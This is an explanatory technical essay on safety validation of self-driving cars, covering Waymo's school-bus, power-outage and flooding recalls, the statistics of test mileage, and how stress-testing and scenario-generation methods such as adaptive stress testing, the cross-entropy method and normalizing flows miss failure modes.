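The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The first known incident was on September 22, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all issued by November 14. There were no collisions.

An attack that hid the bus from the cameras could also have made a car drive past it. But that would have led the engineers to examine the bus detector, while the fault lay in prediction and in the rule about giving way. A search over traffic scenarios might have found the fault if some scenarios included a bus that stayed stopped for a while, and if the tester counted it as a failure when the car moved off early, not only when it came too close to someone.

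Waymo finished installing an update on November 17, 2025, to correct how its cars responded to school buses, but they continued to pass buses improperly. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January 2026, at least four of them after the update. At least one later incident, in Austin on January 12, had a different cause, which was the remote assistant's wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, according to the investigators' preliminary findings in Land Line.

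There may be further causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts before the August release. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But that period was also much longer than the roughly two months in which the faulty release was in wide use, so this doesn't show that the correction made matters worse. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found the correction inadequate, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

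Driving past a stopped school bus is one visible failure with at least two causes. The car can decide on its own to move off, or a remote assistant can give it the wrong answer. The November correction addressed the first cause but could not prevent the second.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. The power cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

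Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally asks remote staff to confirm its choice. With so many signals out at once, these requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over. The confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

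A smaller outage gives little warning, as some invented figures show. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, nobody waits long. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The last car will wait another 15 minutes. Each car behaves as it does in a small outage, but long delays appear only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

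A loss of cellular service may have made matters worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo's account does not mention this. A commentary from Stanford CIS also notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

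No attack on a single car's neural network would have exposed this failure. A car that met one dark signal in a simulator, with a remote assistant free to answer, would most likely have passed. To reproduce the failure, a tester has to simulate many cars together with the staff who support them. The scenario's parameters might include the number of dark signals, the number of cars and the rate at which staff can answer.

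### How far the resemblance goes

A third recall, like the other two cases, involved a combination of conditions, here deep water and a high speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. Hiding the water from the sensors would not have revealed the problem, because the car responded too weakly to water it had detected.

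In all three cases, the car had recognized the bus, the dark signal or the flood, and the problem arose later, in the decision or in the exchange with remote staff. Attack research, however, has concentrated on recognition. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews 21 papers, selected from 9,748 search results, that attacked a vehicle's neural networks and reported what the vehicle then did. Most of the attacks targeted perception, and only one targeted prediction and planning.

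All 21 papers reported failures of the whole vehicle, but this was a condition for inclusion, so the count doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Most of the tests took place in simulation, and most assumed full access to the network under attack, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider less realistic unless the network is leaked or the attacker has a close copy. Their objection concerns how likely sabotage is, but the security case for worst-case testing does not depend on sabotage being common.

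Some road accidents resemble what an adversarial search produces. One is the Santa Monica collision with the student who crossed between queued cars. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that, by the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. A search that varies where and when a pedestrian steps out would find collisions of this kind quickly, because no car can stop in time if the pedestrian steps out too close to it.

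These cases can't show what share of road failures attacks would expose, since they come from one company and are known in detail because regulators or the company wrote them up. They do support a limited version of the 2020 claim. Protecting a car against every published attack on its sign and object detectors would not have fixed the faults behind the school-bus incidents, the power-cut delays or the flood recall.

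### What a clean driving record can prove

The school-bus incidents and the power-cut delays came to light on public roads, which might suggest that enough test driving would have found them first. A short calculation shows how much driving that takes. Suppose that a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

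$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is still 3 in 1,000 miles.

The recent US death rate is close to 1 per 100 million miles, which serves here as the human benchmark. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate, at 95% confidence, is three times that benchmark. It would need 300 million miles without a death to show, at the same confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years to cover that distance. In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, so a large commercial fleet can reach such distances, but only by carrying passengers long before the evidence is complete.

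Miles are also the wrong unit for many failures. A fault in handling school buses can appear only when a car encounters a school bus, so $n$ should count those encounters. If the fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so the whole fleet would reach 30,000 within weeks or a few months. A test fleet with 100 encounters a week would need nearly six years.

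The power cut raises a different problem, because the 7,000 crossings were not 7,000 independent trials. They happened in one city on one day, and the delays had a shared cause. For the question of whether the service copes with a citywide outage, that Saturday is closer to a single trial. If the service had earlier come through three comparable outages without trouble, the upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one would still have been 63%. (For so few trials the exact formula is needed, since $3/n$ would give 100%.)

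Software updates weaken the evidence further. The school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release, so a perfect record under earlier versions could not have ruled it out. A developer who relied on road miles alone would have to restart the count after every release that changes how the car drives. Simulation can repeat the same tests on each new version, and importance sampling can estimate rare failure rates with far fewer runs, but only for conditions that the simulation includes.

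## Why do many search methods find only one kind of failure?

Even when a simulation includes every condition that matters, a search can find only one kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues name three difficulties: a scenario can take many numbers to describe, failures are rare, and they can fall into several modes. These difficulties make each other worse. With few numbers, a tester could try every combination on a grid and would find all but the smallest modes. Testing ten values for each of the four numbers in the cyclist test takes 10,000 runs, but testing ten values for each of 96 sensor errors would take $10^{96}$. Random sampling eventually reaches every mode, but it is slow when failures are rare. Testers therefore use earlier results to guide the search, but the search then tends to return to scenarios similar to those that came close to failure, and it may never reach modes that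 are very different.

### Two corners and one repair

Delecki and colleagues' two-corner problem is small enough to work through by hand. It has two variables, $x_0$ and $x_1$, which are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system fails when $|x_0| \ge 3$ and $x_1 \ge 3$. In driving, $x_0$ could be the error to the left or right in a cyclist's measured position, and $x_1$ how much faster than usual she rides.

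A standard normal number is at least 3 with probability 0.00135, so

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 2 \times 0.00135^2 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

Random sampling finds about one failure in 274,000 draws. Delecki and colleagues print a failure probability of $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for this problem, about ten times what their definition gives. The exponent is probably a misprint, since the ten million draws they report should contain only about 36 failures.

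Suppose a tester finds a failure at $(3.2,\, 3.1)$, and engineers repair the software for the whole right-hand corner. The car now passes a retest at that point and every small variation of it. But the probability of failure has only halved, from 3.6 to 1.8 in a million, because the left-hand corner is as dangerous as before.

Developers commonly keep a suite of difficult scenarios and run it after every update. As *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* points out, such a suite misses any failure it does not already contain. The repaired car would pass every scenario in a suite made only of right-hand failures.

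### What an optimizer returns

The safety margin for this problem is $\rho = 3 - \min(|x_0|, x_1)$, which reaches zero at the edge of either corner. A search that takes small steps towards a lower margin goes right if it starts at $(0.5,\, 0)$ and left if it starts at $(-0.5,\, 0)$. To get from one corner to the other, it would have to cross $x_0 = 0$, where the margin is at least 3, its value in the most ordinary scenario, $(0, 0)$.

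Some optimizers can cross such a barrier to reach a failure. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a random step that makes the margin worse. But the version that the survey by Corso and colleagues describes stops at the first failure it finds, so these steps don't help it collect several kinds.

Restarting the search from random points takes little computation and works well here. The chance that ten restarts all end in the same corner is 1 in 512. Restarting works less well when few starting points lead to one of the modes. If only 1% do, it takes 299 restarts to have a 95% chance of finding that mode. The share of starting points that lead to a mode also may not match how often the mode occurs in traffic, so counting the restarts that end in each corner doesn't measure the risk.

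### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the most extreme one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Lee and colleagues look for likely failures because a search can almost always reach some failure.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the algorithm chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's acceleration, given the current state $s_t$ of the simulation. It earns the logarithm of that disturbance's probability density, and it pays a penalty $\lambda$ if the run ends without a failure:

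$$R = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[\text{no failure}]$$

The logarithms add up to the log density of the whole sequence of disturbances, so if the penalty is large enough, the most likely failure has the highest reward.

In the two-corner problem, the most likely failures are the points nearest the origin, $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, 3)$. They have equal density, so the algorithm can return either one, and finding both doesn't improve its objective. Suppose the left-hand corner begins at $-3.1$ instead of $-3$. Then $(3, 3)$ is the single most likely failure, and a perfect optimizer will return it every time, although the left-hand corner still holds about 42% of all failures. More computing power doesn't help, because the search is designed to find only the most likely failure, and it already does.

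*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, found likelier failures than the earlier tree search and found them more efficiently. But Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that rewarding likelihood can also prevent the search from finding any failure. In the two-corner problem, almost every early trial is safe and receives the same penalty. These trials differ only in likelihood, so the algorithm learns to move towards $(0, 0)$, away from both corners. A common remedy is to make the penalty depend on how close the trial came to a collision.

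In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. The failures they found were strongly biased towards one scenario, in which the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. To get more variety, they added a reward for each new failure in proportion to its average distance from the failures already found. They report that their changes uncovered more of the failure space.

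In the two-corner problem, suppose the search has found $(3, 3)$, and we add to the score of each new failure $\gamma$ times its distance from that point. The point $(-3, 3)$ then scores $6\gamma$ higher than $(3, 3)$, so the second search goes left. But if $\gamma$ is greater than 3, the highest-scoring point moves from the edge of the left corner to $(-\gamma,\, 3)$. With $\gamma = 5$, the search returns $(-5, 3)$, which is about 3,000 times less likely than $(-3, 3)$. The tester has to choose $\gamma$ without knowing how far apart the modes are.

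### Learning a single bell curve

Another approach is to train a generator that produces many dangerous scenarios instead of searching for one. *Learning to Collide* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) did this before the same group proposed its flow-based generator. A neural network takes the car's route and target speed and outputs bell curves for four numbers: the two coordinates of a cyclist's starting position, her direction, and how close the car must come before she sets off. A simulator then runs scenarios drawn from these curves. The network's reward rises as the cyclist gets closer to the car, with a bonus of 10 for a collision and a penalty of 20 for placing her too close to the route at the start.

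The training rule, REINFORCE, adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ after each batch of $N$ scenarios:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the generator's probability density over scenarios, and $J$ is the average reward. Scenarios with a high reward become more likely relative to the rest.

In the two-corner problem, the curve for $x_0$ might start centred on 0. If the best scenarios in the first batch of 16 happen to lie on the right, the centre moves right, and the next batch contains more scenarios from that side. Soon, no batch contains a scenario from the left. A bell curve centred on 0 is unstable because it always wastes some draws on the safe strip between the corners, while a narrow curve inside one corner wastes almost none.

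*Learning to Collide* adds a small reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the scenarios are. But the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so this reward can widen the peak but can't add a second one.

The paper reports that the trained generator covers only some of the possible solutions, even though a cyclist on either side of the route should be able to cause a collision. Six training runs with different initial values each ended in a different stable solution. For future work, the paper suggests using a flow-based model to turn a simple bell curve into a more complex distribution.

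A more flexible generator would not by itself be enough to find several kinds of failure. The network in *Learning to Collide* chooses the cyclist's direction after her position, and the direction can depend on the position in complicated ways, so in principle the network could already produce two separate groups of scenarios. But the reward is an average over scenarios, and once one group causes a collision every time, adding a second group can't raise that average much.

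### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also fits a simple distribution to dangerous scenarios, but it is designed to estimate the probability of failure. It looks for a proposal distribution $q$ that resembles the failure distribution, for use in importance sampling. Corso and colleagues describe a loop, which in the usual version with an adaptive threshold goes as follows:

1. Start with a proposal close to the base distribution, and draw a batch of scenarios.
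2. Simulate them all and sort them by safety margin.
3. Set a temporary threshold so that a fixed fraction, often between 1% and 20%, lies below it. Never set it lower than the real failure threshold.
4. Fit a new proposal to the scenarios below the threshold, and give each one the weight $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$ to correct for how often the old proposal draws it.
5. Draw a new batch from the new proposal, and repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one.

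The temporary threshold lets the search make progress even though failures are rare. In the two-corner problem, a first batch of 1,000 draws will almost certainly contain no failure. Keeping the most dangerous 10% gives about 100 scenarios in which both $|x_0|$ and $x_1$ are above 0.76. If the proposal is a bell curve, fitting it means computing the weighted mean and variance of these scenarios. The new curve is centred near $(0,\, 1.34)$, so the next batch contains larger values of $x_1$. It is also wider in $x_0$, with a standard deviation of 1.42 instead of 1.

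The method has two faults, and which one appears depends largely on luck and the size of the batches. With very large batches, the final curve has the same mean and variance as the full set of failures. For $x_1$, this gives a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27, which fits well. For $x_0$, the failures on the left and right cancel out to a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 3.29. Only 36% of draws then have $|x_0| \ge 3$, and 86% have $x_1 \ge 3$, so

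$$0.362 \times 0.857 \approx 0.31$$

About 31% of the draws fail. The curve covers both corners, but its peak lies in the safe strip between them.

With small batches, the method can lose a corner altogether, which researchers call mode collapse. If it refits the curve to five failures, the chance that all five come from the same corner is 1 in 16, and with two failures it is 1 in 2. A curve fitted to the right-hand corner alone has a mean near $(3.28,\, 3.28)$ and a standard deviation of about 0.27 in each direction. The left-hand failures are then about 25 standard deviations away, so the proposal will never produce one in practice. The weights can correct for a corner that is drawn too rarely, but only if the proposal draws some samples from it.

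Mode collapse can look like an improvement. About 73% of the draws from the right-hand curve fail, compared with 31% from the curve that covers both corners. A tester who judged the two proposals by how many failures they produce would choose the right-hand curve, even though it misses half of the risk.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this problem with a balancing pendulum that can fall to either side. The paper's version of the cross-entropy method pushed the pendulum in only one direction, so it produced only one kind of fall. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, it underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average, close to the 50% expected from missing one of two equally likely falls.

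The cross-entropy method's estimates also agreed closely with one another, so a tester who repeated the method to check it would have become more confident in a wrong answer. The relative error of its estimates varied by only 0.05 between trials. For ordinary random sampling it varied by 0.99, because 50,000 runs contain only about one failure on average.

The same study also suggests the opposite problem. For an F-16 autopilot designed to prevent crashes into the ground, the average disturbance in the fitted proposal was small, so the proposal probably had to be very wide to reach the failures. A wide proposal produces a few failures with very large weights. The estimates were on average 63% too high and varied enormously between trials.

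A mixture of two bell curves could cover both modes. With one curve on each corner, about 73% of draws would fail. However, the tester has to guess the number of modes in advance, and the early batches must contain scenarios from both corners. If the method has kept only right-hand scenarios, it fits both curves to the right-hand corner. Delecki and colleagues tested such a mixture on several problems, including this one, and found it prone to mode collapse.

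### Covering and mode-seeking

The two faults correspond to two ways of measuring how badly a proposal $q$ matches the failure distribution $p^*$. Both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The measure isn't symmetric, so the order matters:

$$D(p^* \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p^*}\!\left[\log \frac{p^*(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\right] \qquad\qquad D(q \,\|\, p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(\mathbf{x})}{p^*(\mathbf{x})}\right]$$

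The forward divergence, on the left, averages over the true failures. It becomes very large if $q$ almost never produces some of them, so minimizing it leads to a proposal that covers every mode, even at the price of many safe draws. The reverse divergence, on the right, averages over the proposal's own draws. It becomes very large if $q$ produces scenarios that aren't failures, but a mode that $q$ never visits hardly affects it. Minimizing it therefore tends to concentrate $q$ on one mode. The two-corner problem shows how strongly they disagree:

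| Proposal | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve across both corners | 2.5 | Infinite |
| Exact copy of the right-hand corner only | Infinite | 0.69 |

The value 0.69 is $\ln 2$, the entire penalty for leaving out half of the failures. If the missing corner held only 1% of the failures, the penalty would be 0.01.

Reinforcement learning with an entropy reward minimizes a reverse divergence. Maximizing the average reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy is the same as minimizing $D(q \,\|\, \pi)$, where the target $\pi(\mathbf{x})$ is proportional to $e^{R(\mathbf{x})/\lambda}$ and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the entropy reward. If $q$ is a single bell curve that can't match all the peaks of this target, it usually fits only one of them.

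The cross-entropy method minimizes the forward divergence, which should protect it from mode collapse. But computing that divergence requires averaging over the true failures, which are unknown, so the method estimates the average from its own weighted samples. If no sample comes from a particular failure region, the estimate includes no penalty for missing that region, and the method can still collapse. It therefore needs both the right divergence and a way to keep sampling regions where it has not yet found a failure.

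### When one failure is enough

For some decisions, the tester needs only one failure. If a release rule requires that the car never hit a cyclist in a given set of scenarios, one collision blocks the release, and finding a second kind of collision would not change that decision. One failure can also be enough when comparing two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to look for failures that occur in a new system but not in an older one, and a single likely example can be reason to send the new version back to its developers.

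Searching for one mode at a time can find them all if engineers repair each failure before the next search. Once the right-hand corner is safe, the only failures left are in the left-hand corner, so the same optimizer will find those next if it still finds any at all. This approach is reasonable when repairs are quick and complete. With twenty modes, however, it takes twenty rounds of searching and repairing, and the engineers can't know during the early rounds whether they are working on the most common fault or the rarest.

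Fixing each failure and searching again also doesn't work when a failure can't be fixed. In the crosswalk simulation of Corso, Du and colleagues, no change to the braking software would stop a pedestrian from walking up to a stationary car. Unless the tester excludes such cases from the definition of failure, the search can keep returning them after every update.

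## How does the flow-based scenario generator work, and what did its tests show?

Ding and colleagues separate two jobs that most search methods combine: finding dangerous scenarios and storing them for reuse. A normalizing flow, a type of generative neural network, learns the distribution of the scenarios collected so far. A separate sampler looks for dangerous scenarios that the flow does not yet produce. Training repeats four steps:

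1. The sampler proposes scenarios for a given route of the ego vehicle.
2. The simulator runs each scenario, and the outcome determines a risk score.
3. The flow adjusts its parameters so that risky and realistic scenarios become more probable.
4. The sampler's target changes, so that scenarios the flow already produces attract it less.

The paper compares this loop to the cross-entropy method, which draws each batch from the distribution it has just fitted. The sampler here instead moves away from what the flow has learned.

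### Bending one peak into several

A normalizing flow turns random noise into scenarios with an invertible function. The noise $\mathbf{z}$ has as many numbers as the scenario, here four, each from a standard bell curve. Let $g$ be the function that turns a scenario back into noise, so that $\mathbf{z} = g(\mathbf{x})$. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of every scenario the flow can generate:

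$$q_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \varphi\big(g(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial g(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|$$

Here $\varphi$ is the noise density, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and the determinant measures how much $g$ enlarges a tiny volume around $\mathbf{x}$.

As an example of the formula, let $x$ be the cyclist's starting distance in metres, and let $g(x) = (x - 20)/5$, so that $x = 20 + 5z$. At 20 metres, the noise density is 0.399 and the slope of $g$ is 1/5, so the scenario density is about 0.080 per metre. It is a fifth of the noise density because the flow spreads the same probability over five times the length.

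A straight-line function like this one can only shift or widen the bell curve. To make several peaks, the function has to bend while staying easy to invert. Ding and colleagues use RealNVP, a design that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio published in 2016, which builds $g$ from a stack of simple layers. For the cyclist, one layer could leave her position $\mathbf{a}$ alone and change her velocity $\mathbf{b}$ by amounts that depend on the position:

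$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} \odot e^{s(\mathbf{a})} + t(\mathbf{a})$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ are neural networks, and they can be arbitrarily complex because they never have to be inverted. Inverting the layer only requires subtracting $t(\mathbf{a})$ and then dividing by $e^{s(\mathbf{a})}$, and both can be computed because the layer doesn't change $\mathbf{a}$. The determinant is the product of the stretching factors $e^{s(\mathbf{a})}$. The next layer changes the position and keeps the velocity fixed. The networks also take the ego vehicle's route as an input, so a single flow can learn a different set of dangerous cyclists for each route.

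A flow can't completely separate failure modes, because it is a continuous invertible function and so always generates some safe scenarios between them. Suppose that a failure requires a number to be below -3 or above 3, with half of the failures on each side. To limit safe scenarios to 0.8% of its draws, a flow could stretch the noise between -0.01 and 0.01 across the six units between the modes, a factor of 300.

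Newer generators use flow matching, which learns to move noise gradually towards realistic samples. *Conditional Flow VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to turn ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones, and *CCFM* (Li, 2026) uses it to control the characteristics of the collisions.

### Danger, plausibility and the weight

The risk score depends on the smallest distance $d$ between the car and the cyclist during a run:

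$$r(\mathbf{x}) = e^{-d(\mathbf{x})}$$

If $d$ is in metres, the score is 1 at zero distance, 0.37 at 1 metre, 0.007 at 5 metres and 0.00005 at 10 metres. A near miss therefore still adds to the score, while misses by 5 and 10 metres both score almost zero. The score doesn't measure the severity of a crash. If the positions are the centres of the car and the bicycle, hitting a cyclist with the front bumper scores lower than hitting one with the door, because the bumper is farther from the car's centre than the door is.

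Ding and colleagues train another flow to represent ordinary traffic. They fit it to recorded cyclists from the inD data by maximizing the average log density of the recordings. This flow estimates the base distribution $p(\mathbf{x})$ and stays fixed while the generator learns. (The paper swaps the letters $p$ and $q$.) Ding and colleagues say that its samples roughly describe the distribution of a cyclist at an intersection. The test uses a simulated intersection, which is also assumed to match the recordings.

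Each scenario then gets a training weight that adds its risk and its density in ordinary traffic, with a constant $\beta$ to balance them:

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = r(\mathbf{x}) + \beta\, p(\mathbf{x})$$

### What weighted likelihood actually learns

The generator learns by weighted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood adjusts a model until it gives the training samples the highest possible log density. The weighted version multiplies each sample's log density by its weight, so an error on a heavily weighted scenario costs more:

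$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim \pi}\big[w(\mathbf{x}) \log q_\theta(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of the scenarios that the sampler collects. Ding and colleagues say that this training makes the log density of a scenario approximately proportional to its risk. The mathematics gives a different answer. Keep the sampler fixed, and define a new distribution from the product of $\pi$ and $w$:

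$$t(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\pi(\mathbf{x})\, w(\mathbf{x})}{W}, \qquad W = \int \pi(\mathbf{x})\, w(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}$$

The objective then splits into two terms:

$$J(\theta) = W\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim t}\left[\log t(\mathbf{x})\right] - D(t \,\|\, q_\theta)\Big)$$

Only the divergence $D$ depends on $\theta$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $q_\theta$ equals $t$. The best possible generator is therefore

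$$q_\theta(\mathbf{x}) \propto \pi(\mathbf{x})\, w(\mathbf{x})$$

So the density, rather than its logarithm, scales linearly with the weight. Suppose the sampler is uniform, $\beta$ is zero, and three scenarios have risk scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At the optimum, their densities are in the ratio 1 : 5 : 10. If the log density instead rose linearly with the risk score between the same endpoints, the ratio would be 1 : 2.8 : 10.

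The paper nevertheless plots risk against log density for a trained generator and describes the relation as linear. Three things could reconcile the plot with the formula. First, a logarithm is almost straight over a short range. Between risk scores of 0.5 and 1, for example, it rises by 0.69 and stays within 0.06 of a straight line. Second, the sampler isn't uniform, and its distribution $\pi$ can bend the curve in either direction. Third, the plot could measure risk by closeness in metres instead of by $r$. Since $\log r = -d$, the relation would then be linear for a uniform sampler with $\beta = 0$. The method doesn't guarantee a linear relation between log density and $r$, so a tester can't rely on one to choose scenarios of medium risk.

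Minimizing the forward divergence $D(t \,\|\, q_\theta)$ helps coverage because it penalizes missing modes. As with the cross-entropy method, though, the penalty doesn't extend to modes that the sampler never visits, so coverage depends on the sampler.

### Adding when one should multiply

Because the weight is the sum $r + \beta p$, a scenario can get a high weight if it is dangerous but rare, or common but safe. In these invented examples, $r$ and $p$ both run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 1.

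| Scenario | Risk $r$ | Frequency $p$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist on a usual path, very near miss | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Cyclist on an almost impossible path, collision | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.0009 |
| Cyclist on the most common path, far from the car | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.0009 |

The sum gives an ordinary crossing where nothing happens the same weight as a collision that almost never occurs, and gives the plausible near miss only about 20% more. The product gives the near miss more than 250 times the weight of either. The failure distribution is also a product, in which the base density is multiplied by one for a failure and by zero for a safe scenario.

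A larger $\beta$ doesn't fix the problem. It lowers the relative weight of the impossible collision, but it raises the relative weight of the harmless crossing even more than that of the near miss.

In practice, the sampler can partly repair this. Because it concentrates on dangerous scenarios, few harmless crossings enter the training data. At the optimum, the density is the product of $\pi$ and $w$, so $\pi$ can favor dangerous scenarios and $w$ plausible ones. This may explain the results that Ding and colleagues plot. A generator trained without the traffic data reproduced all the risky scenarios that the sampler had collected, including cyclists riding against the usual direction. With the traffic data, those cyclists disappeared and the remaining scenarios were closer to the recordings. The plots show that the correction worked in this test. But if the sampler collected many harmless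 scenarios, a generator trained with the same formula would learn to produce them too.

### A sampler that loses interest in what the flow knows

The sampler moves through the space of scenarios towards higher values of

$$c(\mathbf{x}) = r(\mathbf{x}) - \gamma\, q_\theta(\mathbf{x})$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much $c$ falls for scenarios that the generator already produces. Suppose two modes each have a risk score of 1, and $\gamma$ is 2. Before the flow has learned anything, $c$ is close to 1 at both. Once the flow has learned the first mode and gives it a density of 0.4, $c$ falls to 0.2 there but stays at 1 at the second mode, so the second mode is now the better target.

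To climb, the sampler needs the slope of $c$, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. Ding and colleagues estimate it with natural evolution strategies, a method that tries random small changes and sees which ones help. From the current scenario, the method draws $M$ random directions $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ from a bell curve, takes a step of size $h$ in each, and averages the directions in proportion to the values it finds:

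$$\nabla c(\mathbf{x}) \approx \frac{1}{hM} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i\, c(\mathbf{x} + h\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i)$$

Suppose the sampler is adjusting a single number with a step size of 0.1, and the directions +1 and -1 give values of 0.42 and 0.38. The estimated slope is 0.2, so the sampler moves in the positive direction. Every trial needs a simulator run to compute the risk, but the flow supplies $q_\theta$ without one. If each estimate uses ten trials, a limit of 3,000 runs allows 300 moves.

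The paper tests the sampler on a toy target with four peaks. A sampler that followed only the risk score got stuck at one peak. Another added a bonus for points about which little was known, as estimated by a statistical model called a Gaussian process. It could reach all four peaks but also spent samples on unimportant regions and collected unbalanced data. The sampler that used the generator's density covered all four peaks more evenly. The evidence is a set of scatter plots, which don't show how often each sampler would succeed over many runs.

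In larger problems, the avoidance term could push the sampler out of one mode without leading it to another. Far from every known failure, the risk score and the generator's density are both close to zero, so $c$ is flat and the estimated slope is mostly noise. Starting the sampler from many random points helps, but finding a small mode would again depend on starting near it by chance.

The other difficulty is choosing $\gamma$, because the right value depends on the units and the number of variables. If the generated scenarios are spread evenly over a square of 10 by 10 metres and a velocity range of 5 by 5 metres a second, their density is 1/2,500. The avoidance term then matters only if $\gamma$ is in the thousands, unless the tester rescales the variables. If $\gamma$ is too small, the sampler stays in the first mode. If it is too large, $c$ becomes negative at every mode the flow has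 learned, and an unexplored but harmless scenario, where $c$ is near zero, scores higher than a dangerous one from those modes.

### One cyclist and ten routes

The main experiment used the CARLA intersection and the four numbers for the cyclist's starting position and velocity. Ding and colleagues posted the paper in September 2020 and revised it until December, and its versions describe the ego vehicle differently. In one, the vehicle uses a PID controller, a simple feedback rule that keeps it on a planned route. In the other, it uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for keeping a safe gap to traffic ahead. Both versions report the same results, so it is unclear which controller produced them. This matters because a controller that only follows its route makes no attempt to avoid a cyclist. Its collisions would show where and when the two paths cross, but would be weak evidence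 of faults in decision-making.

After training, each method generated 1,000 scenarios for each of ten routes. The table gives the average collision rate, its spread across the routes, and the number of simulator runs used in training.

| Method | Training runs | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search, 100 values for each number | 100,000,000 | 100% |
| Hand-designed rules from a CARLA driving challenge | – | 35% ± 21% |
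| Uniform random sampling | – | 9% ± 1% |
| Reinforcement learning with one bell curve | 1,000 | 97% ± 2% |
| Reinforcement learning with several bell curves | 1,000 | 98% ± 1% |
| Flow with a uniform sampler | 100,000 | 100% |
| Flow with a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler | 1,000 | 100% |
| Flow with the adaptive sampler | 3,000 | 100% |

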